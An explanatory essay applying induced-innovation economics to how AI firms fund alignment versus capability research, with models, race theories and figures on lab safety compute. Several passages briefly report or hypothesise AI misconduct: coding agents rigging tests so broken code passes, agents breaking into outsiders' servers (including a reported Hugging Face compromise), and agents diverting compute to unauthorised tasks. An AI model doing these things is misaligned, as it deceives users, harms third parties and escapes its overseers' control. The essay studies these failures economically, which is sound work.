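# When firms pay for alignment research: what the theory and evidence of induced innovation imply

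## Induced innovation and the funding of alignment research

Induced innovation is the hypothesis that a change in prices or other incentives changes what inventors work on. Economists have used it to explain why American agriculture developed ever larger machines while Japanese agriculture developed better rice, and why patents on energy-saving devices have tended to follow energy prices. It may also help explain what makes a profit-seeking AI developer pay for alignment research, and whether anything can make it pay before a serious failure. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend.

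### Hicks's hypothesis and its revival

The British economist John Hicks proposed the idea in 1932, in the chapter *Distribution and Economic Progress* of *The Theory of Wages*. Hicks wanted to know why so many inventions saved labour and so few saved capital. He allowed that part of the pattern might be an illusion, since labour-saving machines cause more social friction and attract more notice. But he thought the main reason was that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital is a "spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", namely the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than the labour force for several centuries, so inventors had looked for ways to use less labour.

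Suppose the wages of supermarket cashiers go up. A shop can close a few tills or buy self-service checkouts that are already on the market. Higher wages also make a better checkout machine worth more to every shop, so a manufacturer that had no reason to improve its scanner now has one. Improving the scanner in response is induced innovation, but closing tills or buying existing machines is not, because neither involves any invention.

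Hicks called inventions that result from a price change "induced" and all others "autonomous". He added that some induced inventions would have been profitable even at the old prices, but nobody looked for them until prices changed. Similarly, an AI developer might find a training method only because a scandal forced it to search, then keep the method because customers prefer the resulting model.

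W. E. G. Salter objected that a competitive firm pays each input what its last unit adds to the value of output, so at the margin no input is more expensive than any other relative to what it adds, and the firm has no reason to save on one in particular. In *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*, Hayami and Ruttan (1971) replied with Syed Ahmad's argument that a given research budget can buy any of several new techniques, and that the one that saves the expensive input cuts costs the most. They tested the idea on farming in the United States and Japan between 1880 and 1960. In the United States, the power available to each male farm worker rose from 1.8 to 40.9 horsepower. In Japan, which had far less land per worker, research went mainly into crop varieties that responded well to fertiliser, and fertiliser use rose from 13 to 260 kilograms per hectare. Price ratios accounted for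 more than 80 percent of the variation in land and power per worker in the American data. The same regressions worked poorly for Japan, and Hayami and Ruttan had strong reservations about their data.

The formal theory took longer to fix. The models of the 1960s assumed that firms maximise their current rate of cost reduction. As Acemoglu explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies* (2014), this is an odd goal for a company that wants profits over many years. In directed technical change, the modern version that Acemoglu and others developed from 1998 onward, inventors hold a monopoly on what they invent and choose the field where that monopoly will earn the most.

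The revised theory still does not explain how firms learn and search. Ruttan later complained in *Sources of Technical Change* that these processes "remain inside a black box". This matters a good deal for AI because an economist can use the theory to predict that a developer will spend more on alignment when failures cost it more, but not that the spending will produce a solution.

### Alignment research and capability research

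*Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) describes alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to do what users intend. Here, alignment research also includes work on getting a system to do what its developer intends, and on detecting when it departs from those intentions. Capability research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, such as write longer programs or solve harder math problems.

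Much of the work that improves alignment also improves products. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, rigs the tests on hard tasks so that broken code appears to pass. The agent is misaligned, because its user wanted working software. It is also a bad product, so a developer that trains this behavior away has a better one to sell. Bryan and Teodoridis expect more controllable AI to emerge this way, as a by-product of firms competing to build better coding assistants, even if none of them is thinking about safety.

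Ordinary competition pays for alignment research on failures that customers notice and care about, so this research needs no special inducement. The difficulty is funding research on other failures. If an agent finishes its user's task by breaking into a stranger's server, for example, the user may get exactly what they asked for, and the developer would gain no extra sales by preventing the break-in.

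### Why energy has a price and misalignment mostly does not

A factory that wastes gas pays for the waste on its next bill. An engineer who designs a boiler that burns a tenth less gas can charge the factory for part of the saving. When the price of gas rises, the saving and the market for the boiler both grow, without anyone having to organise it.

The smoke from the same boiler harms the neighbours, who are not party to the sale of gas or boilers, and it costs the factory nothing unless a government steps in. Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning an effect of a transaction on people outside it. Misalignment resembles the smoke more than the gas. For example, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models compromised the platform of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, after resorting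 to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI was not selling.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the comparison with pollution directly, and adds that firms tend to spend too little on prevention when the consequences arrive late or are hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incentives to prevent harm weaken further when nobody can trace it to its source. Bryan and Teodoridis are warier of the analogy because a government can tax the damage when a factory pollutes a river, whereas the size and even the nature of the harm from AI keep changing as the technology develops. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could set the right tax, but it does not change who bears the harm in the meantime.

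Markets do exert some discipline on AI agents, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models how much. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert part of it to an unauthorised task. Diversion leaves less useful AI work for employees to build on, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agent more reason to do it, since the agent gives some weight to the firm's profits. But diversion also raises the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output, and each investor ignores the small amount that its own agents add to that probability. Firms can therefore install too much AI capacity in the one-sector version of the model, though an example with two sectors can reverse the result. Pinter also asked leading AI models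 for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied little diversion and little added danger from the common loss, at least for now, but these are informed guesses, and the adverse scenarios were much worse.

A second problem is that research creates spillovers, which are benefits that others get without paying for them. If one developer spends years finding a way to detect deception in AI systems and publishes it, its competitors can use the method at a fraction of the cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety research combines spillovers with large upfront costs, so exploratory work is probably in short supply. Because capability research also leaks to competitors, spillovers explain why firms may do too little research of every kind. The externality is needed to explain why the research they do fund should lean towards capability.

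### What can stand in for a price

If the market does not charge a developer for harm to outsiders, something else has to, and the main candidates are customer demand, liability, regulation and incidents. The first three can raise the private share of harm, which is the fraction of the damage from a failure that the responsible firm pays for. An incident can also raise it, mostly by triggering the other three.

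Customer demand comes closest to an ordinary price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The running example is a set of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. A safer model saves the agencies money by protecting their reputations, and the provider captures part of that saving when it bargains with them over the access fee. The provider therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if no court or newspaper blames it for errors. Because it captures only part of the saving, it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy confines the model to lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, and leaves out catastrophic risks. A travel agency has much less reason to pay for protection against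 a disaster that would strike everyone, whichever model the agency had bought, than to pay to avoid embarrassment.

Liability makes a firm compensate the people it has harmed, while regulation sets requirements in advance and punishes firms that miss them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) treats both as corrections for markets that reward safety too little. Either can work before it is enforced, since a company that foresees a lawsuit or a burdensome law has a reason to spend on safety now. But regulation can overlook an important technology. Bryan and Teodoridis observe that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than a hundred pages and never used the words "large language model". They also argue that under liability, a developer that pays for all the harm from an experiment but collects only some of the benefit will experiment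 too little.

Incidents are harder to classify because a failure both harms the developer directly, through repairs and lost trust, and changes what people believe about the next failure. Customers may leave, victims may sue and legislators may start drafting rules. A firm that spends more on safety after an accident may therefore be responding to the accident itself or to a rule it now expects. The higher spending alone doesn't show which, and the difference matters to anyone who hopes to produce the same response without an accident.

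All four also reach the firm less regularly than a price does. Gas users see what they are paying every month. Serious accidents are rare, lawsuits take years and legislatures act irregularly, so a developer setting next year's research budget has to guess at most of what a failure would cost. The farming case shows that a signal can also need people to convey it. Much of the research that Hayami and Ruttan studied took place in public experiment stations, and they thought the stations responded best where farmers had organised to press for what they needed. Most of the people whom a misaligned system might harm next year do not know that they are the ones at risk, which makes it hard for them to organise in the same way.

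### Measuring the response

Even a signal in the right direction may be too weak to matter. Economists measure the strength of a response by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) used data on 41 countries to estimate how machinery makers respond to the wages their customers pay. The elasticity of automation patents with respect to low-skill wages was between 2 and 5, so a one percent rise in those wages brought two to five percent more automation patents. Patents on other machinery did not rise, which makes the study good evidence for Hicks because it shows that research changed direction as well as grew.

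Other responses are far weaker. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, reports an estimate by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer that 10 percent more spending on pollution control by American industries was associated with only 1.5 percent more research on it, an elasticity of 0.15. Jaffe and Palmer found no relationship when they used patent counts instead of research budgets, so whether a study detects any induced innovation can depend on the measure it uses.

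Patents are still the usual measure, partly because company accounts seldom break research down by purpose. Patent offices sort inventions finely enough for a researcher to separate devices that control nitrogen oxides from those that control sulphur dioxide. Patent counts by application date also track research activity well. Each patent cites earlier ones, so economists can follow how new work builds on old.

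Patent counts have considerable limits as a measure of innovation. Most patents have little commercial value and a few have a great deal, but a simple count gives a trivial improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. Patenting also requires a firm to publish its invention, which many firms would rather keep secret. The tendency to patent differs between industries and changes over time. Popp addressed this in work on energy by using each field's share of all successful domestic patent applications, which cancels out any change that affects every field equally.

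That remedy does little for alignment. AI developers publish much of their alignment research as papers and keep much of the rest internal, and patent examiners have no reason to sort training methods by whether they make a model more obedient or merely more useful. Producing an AI counterpart to the energy and pollution estimates therefore requires counting staff, computing time or publications instead, and deciding how to classify work that serves both purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* found in January 2025 that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Pinter and Tsoy have since developed theory, but neither measures how much more a developer spends on alignment when the cost of a failure rises.

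## How a profit-seeking firm divides research between capability and alignment

Theories of directed technical change assume that inventors work in whichever field will earn them the most, so they must explain why some fields earn more than others. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) identifies two main forces. The price effect draws inventors towards whatever is scarce and expensive, as Hicks had proposed, while the market size effect draws them towards whatever people use in large amounts. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) combines both effects in a ratio of expected profits, which also includes a term for the knowledge stock, the past research in a field on which new research builds.

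### The profit ratio

In their model, the economy runs on a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind power and coal power. In each period every scientist chooses one of the two and tries to improve a machine that its producers use. A scientist who succeeds gets a patent on the better machine for one period. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, equals

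(ratio of success rates) × (ratio of prices)^(1/(1−α)) × (ratio of workforces) × (ratio of knowledge stocks)

where every ratio puts clean over dirty. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how heavily production relies on machines. The exponent is greater than one because a higher price for wind power makes each turbine more valuable and also leads producers to buy more turbines. The workforce stands for market size, since more workers need more machines. The knowledge stock matters because a success improves a machine by a fixed percentage, which is worth more on a machine that is already good.

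Suppose wind power sells for 20 percent more than coal power, but the wind sector has half as many workers and its machines are half as good. If research is equally likely to succeed in both fields and α is one third, the ratio of expected earnings from wind research to those from coal research is 1.31 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.33. A scientist can expect to earn three times as much from coal, so every scientist works on coal. Only coal machines improve, which makes the ratio even lower in the next period.

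For an AI developer, the price term is what customers will pay for a better-aligned system, and market size is how many would pay it. The knowledge stock consists of methods, software and trained people. Market size can strongly affect innovation. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) cites an estimate that a one percent larger market for a type of drug leads to about four percent more new non-generic drugs. Alignment research has a large market where it makes a product more reliable, but almost none where it protects people other than the customer.

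### Substitutes or complements

The terms of the ratio also affect one another. Better wind turbines make wind power cheaper, which lowers the price term, but they also draw workers into wind, which raises the market size term. The net effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two inputs when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above one and complements if it is below one. Wind and coal power are substitutes because a kettle works equally well on either, while tyres and engines are complements because a car needs both.

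Once prices and workforces have adjusted, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research depends on the ratio of clean to dirty knowledge stocks raised to the power (1−α)(ε−1), apart from success rates and a correction for the current period's research. If α is again one third and the clean field has half the knowledge of the dirty one, clean research earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research when ε is 3, and 26 percent more when ε is 0.5. Research therefore goes to the field that is ahead if the two are substitutes, and to the one that is behind if they are complements.

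Research can go to the field that is behind, as it did in American farming after the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion that ruined much Midwestern farmland in the 1930s. Acemoglu's review describes work by Jacob Moscona finding that plant breeders shifted their efforts towards the crops that had suffered most. If market size had been the stronger force, they would have abandoned those crops for healthier ones.

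Whether a temporary intervention can change the direction of research also depends on ε. Acemoglu and colleagues call the inputs strong substitutes when ε is at least 1/(1−α), which is 1.5 in the example. A temporary subsidy to clean research is then enough to prevent an environmental disaster, provided the environment starts in good enough condition. Once the clean field catches up, scientists choose it without a subsidy. The gap widens every year the subsidy is delayed, so catching up takes longer. With weaker substitutes, the policy has to be permanent. With complements, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on how scientists divide their time, since they would have moved to the lagging field anyway.

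Alignment and capability are mostly complements. A coding agent is of little use if it rigs the tests, however much code it can write, or if it is honest but cannot program. As agents take on longer tasks, each hidden error costs the customer more, so the price of reliability should rise and draw research towards it. ε describes how users combine the results of the two kinds of research, so they can be complements even though they compete for the same researchers and computer chips.

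The complementarity between capability and alignment encourages alignment research only on failures that harm the customer. If a failure harms only outsiders, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the price term for preventing it is close to zero, however far that kind of alignment falls behind capability.

Energy is also an imperfect comparison. Wind power reduces pollution by replacing coal, whereas alignment reduces the harm done by the capability it accompanies, like a filter on a coal plant's chimney. In the environmental model, when clean and dirty output are complements, disaster follows unless growth stops, because more clean output requires more dirty output. That result does not apply to AI, because better alignment can make the same capability less harmful.

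Some choices in AI are between substitutes. Two designs might do the same job, one reasoning in text that people can read and the other in numbers that nobody can interpret. If the second design got ahead, research would tend to stay with it. Lensman (2025), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Innovation*, adds that established firms also have their expertise in the current technology, which gives them another reason to stay with it. New entrants are more likely to favour a new technology with more room to grow. Concentrating research in a few firms can therefore delay or prevent the new technology, and Lensman finds that this fits the history of mRNA vaccines. Since a few firms do most frontier AI research, an early, temporary push could greatly affect which design they choose, even if it did little to change the general balance between alignment and capability.

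### Why the market can choose the wrong direction

Economists who accept that governments should support research often add that the market should decide its direction. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu takes a middle position. He argues that firms are better than officials at trying out new methods, but that some distortions are systematic, and a government can correct the measurable ones without guessing which invention will succeed. He tries to measure two of them, harm to outsiders and differences in markups (how far above cost a firm can price its product).

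Consider two technologies with equal markups, of which only the second harms outsiders. Let τ be that harm as a fraction of what the technology adds to output. The best ratio of the second technology to the first, divided by the ratio that the market produces, is

(1 − τ)^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the workers who use each technology, and δ is path dependence, the degree to which a lead in one field makes further progress there easier. The formula holds when δσ is below one. With τ at 20 percent, σ at 1.5 and δ at 0.3, the result is 0.54, so relative to the other technology, the harmful one should be only about half as advanced as the market makes it. If σ is 0.5, as it might be for complements, the result is 0.88, so the same harm distorts research less when people need both technologies to advance together. This is mildly reassuring about AI, but only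 if the harm is modest. With τ at 90 percent, the result falls to 0.26 even with σ at 0.5.

Capability research probably also earns higher markups than alignment research. Acemoglu's main example is medicine, where treatments for late-stage disease appear to earn higher markups than prevention. Bristol-Myers Squibb charged $120,000 for a four-dose course of the melanoma drug Yervoy, which extends life by about four months. Similarly, an AI developer can charge more for a model that solves harder problems, but it can't easily charge for preventing a disaster.

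Acemoglu also discusses fashion among researchers but does not try to quantify it. Many AI researchers most prize advances that match human performance, which leads them towards automation and away from tools that help people work. Prestige could also attract researchers to alignment, so the direction of fashion's effect is less certain than the direction of the effect of unpriced harm.

### A model of one developer's budget

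The profit ratio describes how scientists sort themselves between fields. A developer also has to decide how much to spend, and a simpler model is better for that. Suppose one type of failure would do total harm *L*, and that without alignment research it would happen with probability *p*. Spending an amount *a* on alignment reduces the probability to *p*·exp(−*ka*), where *k* measures how productive the research is. The firm pays a share *s* of the harm, so its expected cost is

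*a* + *s*·*L*·*p*·exp(−*ka*)

The firm should keep spending until its last dollar saves it exactly one dollar of expected damage. That happens when *k*·*s*·*L*·*p*·exp(−*ka*) equals 1, which gives

*a* = (1/*k*)·ln(*s*·*L*·*p*·*k*)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the harm is $50 billion, the initial probability is 5 percent, and *k* is 0.01 per $1 million, so that each extra $69 million halves the probability. These round numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

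| Private share of harm | Alignment spending | Remaining probability of failure | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% or less | $0 | 5% | $2.5 billion |
| 10% | $92 million | 2% | $1 billion |
| 20% | $161 million | 1% | $500 million |
| 100% | $322 million | 0.2% | $100 million |

If the firm must pay for 4 percent of the harm, it expects to pay $100 million in damages. Its first million dollars of research would cut this by one percent, or $1 million, so the firm only breaks even. Below 4 percent, it would lose money on the first dollar, so it spends nothing. A rational, well-informed firm can therefore ignore a real danger. Other people are worse off when the firm's share is low. Raising it from 10 percent to 100 percent would add $230 million in research and prevent $900 million in expected harm.

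Once a firm bears 4 percent of the harm, each further doubling of its share adds the same $69 million in spending. The percentage response shrinks as the share grows, with the elasticity of spending with respect to the share falling from about 1.1 at 10 percent to 0.3 at 100 percent. Two studies of otherwise identical firms could therefore find quite different elasticities if one firm already bore more of the harm. This is a reason to be careful about applying any single estimate from energy or pollution to AI.

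Incidents, liability and regulation enter the model at different points. An incident raises the firm's estimate of the probability *p*. If that estimate goes from 5 to 10 percent, a firm with a 10 percent share of the losses increases its spending from $92 million to $161 million. Liability that doubles the share to 20 percent increases spending by the same amount but has a different effect on safety. If the firm's estimate is correct, the probability that remains after it spends its chosen budget is 1/(*k*·*s*·*L*), which does not depend on *p*. If the true probability was always 10 percent, the old budget left a probability of 4 percent, and the incident lowers it to the 2 percent the firm had expected. If the true probability is 5 percent and the share doubles instead, the remaining probability falls from 2 to 1 percent. An incident can correct the firm's estimate, but it makes the firm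 give more weight to other people's losses only if it also leads to lawsuits, lost customers or new rules.

A regulator could set a minimum budget for alignment research. A minimum of $150 million would force the firm with a 10 percent share to spend more but would not affect the firm with a 20 percent share, which already spends more than that. The regulator could instead set a high spending standard and charge a firm 50 cents for every dollar by which it falls short. Each dollar of research up to the standard would then cost the firm a net 50 cents, and the firm with a 10 percent share would spend $161 million, as long as the standard was at least that high. Either rule gives the firm a reason to buy the cheapest work that counts as alignment, which may have a low *k*. A rule based on results avoids this problem but requires a reliable way to measure them.

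The model assumes one failure, one year and a known value of *k*, but a real developer has to guess at all of these. It also assumes that the firm can pay its share, which may not be true if the harm is very large.

### What competition does to the budget

Alignment research uses researchers and chips that could have kept the firm ahead of a rival. Suppose the firm therefore loses 50 cents in profit for every dollar it spends on alignment. Each dollar must now save the firm $1.50 to be worth spending. With a 10 percent share of the harm, the firm cuts its spending from $92 million to about $51 million, and the remaining probability of harm rises from 2 to 3 percent. The smallest share at which it spends anything rises from 4 to 6 percent. If the lost profit is $1.50 per dollar, a firm with a 10 percent share spends nothing.

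Alignment spending can also increase sales. If each alignment dollar brings in 50 cents of extra sales, the same firm spends $161 million. Tsoy's model of safety bargaining between a provider and its customers is one example, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) allows for safety work that also advances capability.

The 50 cents is an assumption. In a real race the amount would depend on what rivals do, and race models are meant to explain it. The best known is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise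 the AI causes a disaster. Unlike an ordinary firm, a team may also dislike a rival's success for its own sake. This enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level times *e*, the enmity between teams. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of μ/(*en*), and teams choose that level, or full safety if it exceeds 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams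 and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that disaster can become more likely when teams know each other's capabilities. If both teams in the first example have this knowledge, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a narrow lead has to cut safety to stay in front. Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With μ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

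This model's main weakness here is that firms give up nothing but speed to gain safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide a limited budget between speed and safety, which is much closer to the choice between capability and alignment. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

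This limits the effect of a larger private loss. The 10 percent in the budget model is a share of the harm from the firm's own failures, so the firm can avoid that loss by preventing them. A loss the firm would suffer no matter who caused the disaster gives it much less reason to leave the race. This also suggests why a developer might sincerely ask for regulation while refusing to slow down alone, since a common rule restrains its rivals too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can increase safety as well as speed, so limiting computing power could make AGI more dangerous.

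*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into impatience, neglect of risks to others, and the contest itself. In the budget model, neglect of risks to others corresponds roughly to the private share of harm, and the contest to the lost lead. These two need different remedies because liability can raise the private share without weakening the contest, and an agreement to slow down together can reduce the cost of a lost lead without making anyone pay for harm.

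Such an agreement may sometimes hold without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Firms that are level with each other can both pause if they have not gone too far beyond what is safe, but otherwise they race. Racing also remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by stopping alone, even when safety improves almost as fast as firms can develop AI, so faster alignment research does not guarantee that firms will wait for it.

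*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who saw a rival choose unsafe development were much more likely to choose it themselves in the next round. Players chose it less often when their private risk was highest, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. These results are only suggestive for companies, because boards may not behave like players in a game. If developers do behave similarly, a given increase in liability may deter unsafe development less when a rival is visibly choosing it.

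### Two older objections

Ahmad replied to Salter that a firm does best to pick the invention that cuts its costs the most. This reasoning also applies to the budget model. A dollar of alignment research saves an amount proportional to the firm's expected damages, so the research becomes a better investment as those damages grow.

Salter is still partly right. A firm facing a larger bill for failures will welcome any way of reducing it. Instead of doing research, it can release its model to fewer customers, write contracts that shift the blame, or lobby for a cap on damages. Restricting a release may make people safer, but shifting blame only reduces *s*. Higher liability leads to more alignment research only where research is cheaper for the firm than the alternatives.

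William Nordhaus objected in 1973 that the theory of induced innovation took the set of possible inventions as given. It assumed that the trade-off between saving labour and saving capital stayed fixed, even after decades of work on one of them. Such a theory cannot explain how technology develops over time, because each invention changes what inventors can do next.

In the directed technical change model of Acemoglu and colleagues, the division of research depends on each field's stock of knowledge, which grows in proportion to the number of scientists working in the field. Today's research choices therefore determine what is profitable tomorrow. This explanation is only partial, because the rule for how knowledge grows is itself an assumption. In the basic version, research on coal adds nothing to knowledge about wind. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* allows each field to build on the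 other's knowledge and uses patents to estimate how strongly fields depend on their own past research. Alignment has no comparable patent record. It probably benefits a lot from capability research, which supplies the systems to study and better tools for studying them, but capability research may also make failures more likely or more harmful.

Nordhaus's objection also applies to the budget model, because the model treats *k* as fixed. Suppose alignment research is at first only a fifth as productive, with *k* at 0.002. A firm that bears 10 percent of the harm then spends nothing on it. If only the firm's own research can raise *k*, then *k* stays at 0.002 and the firm never starts spending. But if someone else's research raises *k* above 0.004, the firm begins to spend its own money, even if liability, regulation and its beliefs about the danger stay the same.

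## What AI firms spend on alignment and which work pays for itself

To tell whether a lawsuit or a new rule has increased alignment research, an economist needs to know how much firms were already doing. The most useful figures measure computing power, or compute, instead of money, but they give only a rough baseline because they cover different activities at different companies. The economist also needs to know which kinds of alignment research a developer can sell, to see which part of that baseline needs outside pressure.

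### Anthropic's estimate

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company reported how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other inputs to AI research.

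Anthropic used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute for safety research between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Safety research accounted for about 12 percent of the compute used in research tasks that AI carried out.

Anthropic called these estimates conservative. It excluded work that improves both safety and capability, as well as some of the compute that runs safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. It also said that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A researcher can spend a month reading transcripts for signs of deception and use very little compute, while one training run can occupy thousands of chips. The share of compute may therefore understate the share of staff time.

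Research that stops a coding agent from rigging its tests improves both safety and the product, so it probably falls outside the 6 percent. If so, the figure omits much of the alignment research that ordinary competition pays for. It is closer to a measure of the alignment work that needs some other incentive, although "safety" usually also includes research on preventing deliberate misuse.

Safety's share of compute in a single week can also be misleading. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, of which 6 go to safety and 40 to a large training run. When the run ends, safety's share rises to 10 percent, although nobody is doing any more safety research. Over longer periods, the share shows whether research has changed direction, but not whether there is more safety research, because total compute also grows. If a company's research compute triples while safety's share falls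 from 6 to 4 percent, the amount of safety research still doubles.

Both also depend on how the company separates safety research from capability work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for limiting how much compute companies use on capability. It would count doubtful cases as capability work, since a company under a limit has a reason to relabel its activities. Anthropic's count is similarly strict. If Anthropic started to count mixed work as safety research, it could report a large increase without its researchers changing what they do.

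Anthropic calls its measures prototypes and says that comparisons between companies still need a common method and independent checks. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean were still proposing, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that AI companies publish audited accounts of their compute, as part of a plan to shift compute away from capability research. Without such accounts, there is no standard way to compare Anthropic's 6 percent with the share at Google or Meta.

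The cost of safety compute is also hard to see in a company's accounts, because it includes the value of what the same chips could have done instead, such as serving customers or advancing capability. Gan compares taking compute from these two uses and finds that taking it from customers costs less if finishing the current period of rapid development would improve the company's services enough.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

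In mid-2023 OpenAI pledged to give a new "superalignment" team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. Tech Brew describes the team's job as preventing AI from disempowering humanity or causing its extinction.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into broader research. A few days later Kahn (2024), citing unnamed people familiar with the team's work, reported that the team had never received the 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power it was promised. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. Tech Brew reports that The New Yorker later put the team's share at 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest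 hardware.

Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, safety's share of its compute could have fallen quickly, because the pledge covered 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by 2023. If its total compute had then quadrupled, that amount would have been 5 percent of the total. OpenAI's 1 to 2 percent is also hard to compare with Anthropic's 6 percent, because it covers one team and other people at OpenAI also worked on alignment.

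In the budget model, a firm's spending depends on the private cost of failure and on how productive the research is. OpenAI's pledge changed neither, and nobody outside the company could enforce it. When the company had other uses for the chips, the team had little leverage except the threat to leave. Some members did leave, and by August 2024 nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had gone, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Losing researchers who are hard to replace hurts a firm, but that prospect was not enough to make OpenAI deliver the compute.

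OpenAI has since accepted a large cost for running a safeguard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that in August 2026 the company introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. The system adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this. Because this is not research spending, it cannot be added to a research budget or compared with the 2023 pledge. But it shows that a developer can absorb a substantial safety cost when it considers the danger serious enough.

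### What company researchers published

Published papers give a different view of the baseline. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched for papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or its first author worked there. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 and assigned each to the best-fitting topic.

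| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better ways of training models on human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, for example through formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
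| Model organisms (simple, deliberate examples of misaligned AI) | 1 |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI systems that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback and interpretability account for 50 of the 80 papers. The count excludes Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google, as well as the three companies' unpublished work. A paper on how to defeat a model's defences might help attackers, whereas interpretability papers reveal little they could use. The gap between 19 papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness may therefore partly reflect what the companies were willing to publish.

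Delaney and colleagues therefore also considered what a company gains from each topic, and they identified three incentives. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and it protects the company from some of the embarrassment of an accident. Research can also help a company comply with regulation, such as rules that require it to explain AI decisions. And some safety research makes products more useful. The researchers left out the personal values of employees and managers, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the sums involved grow.

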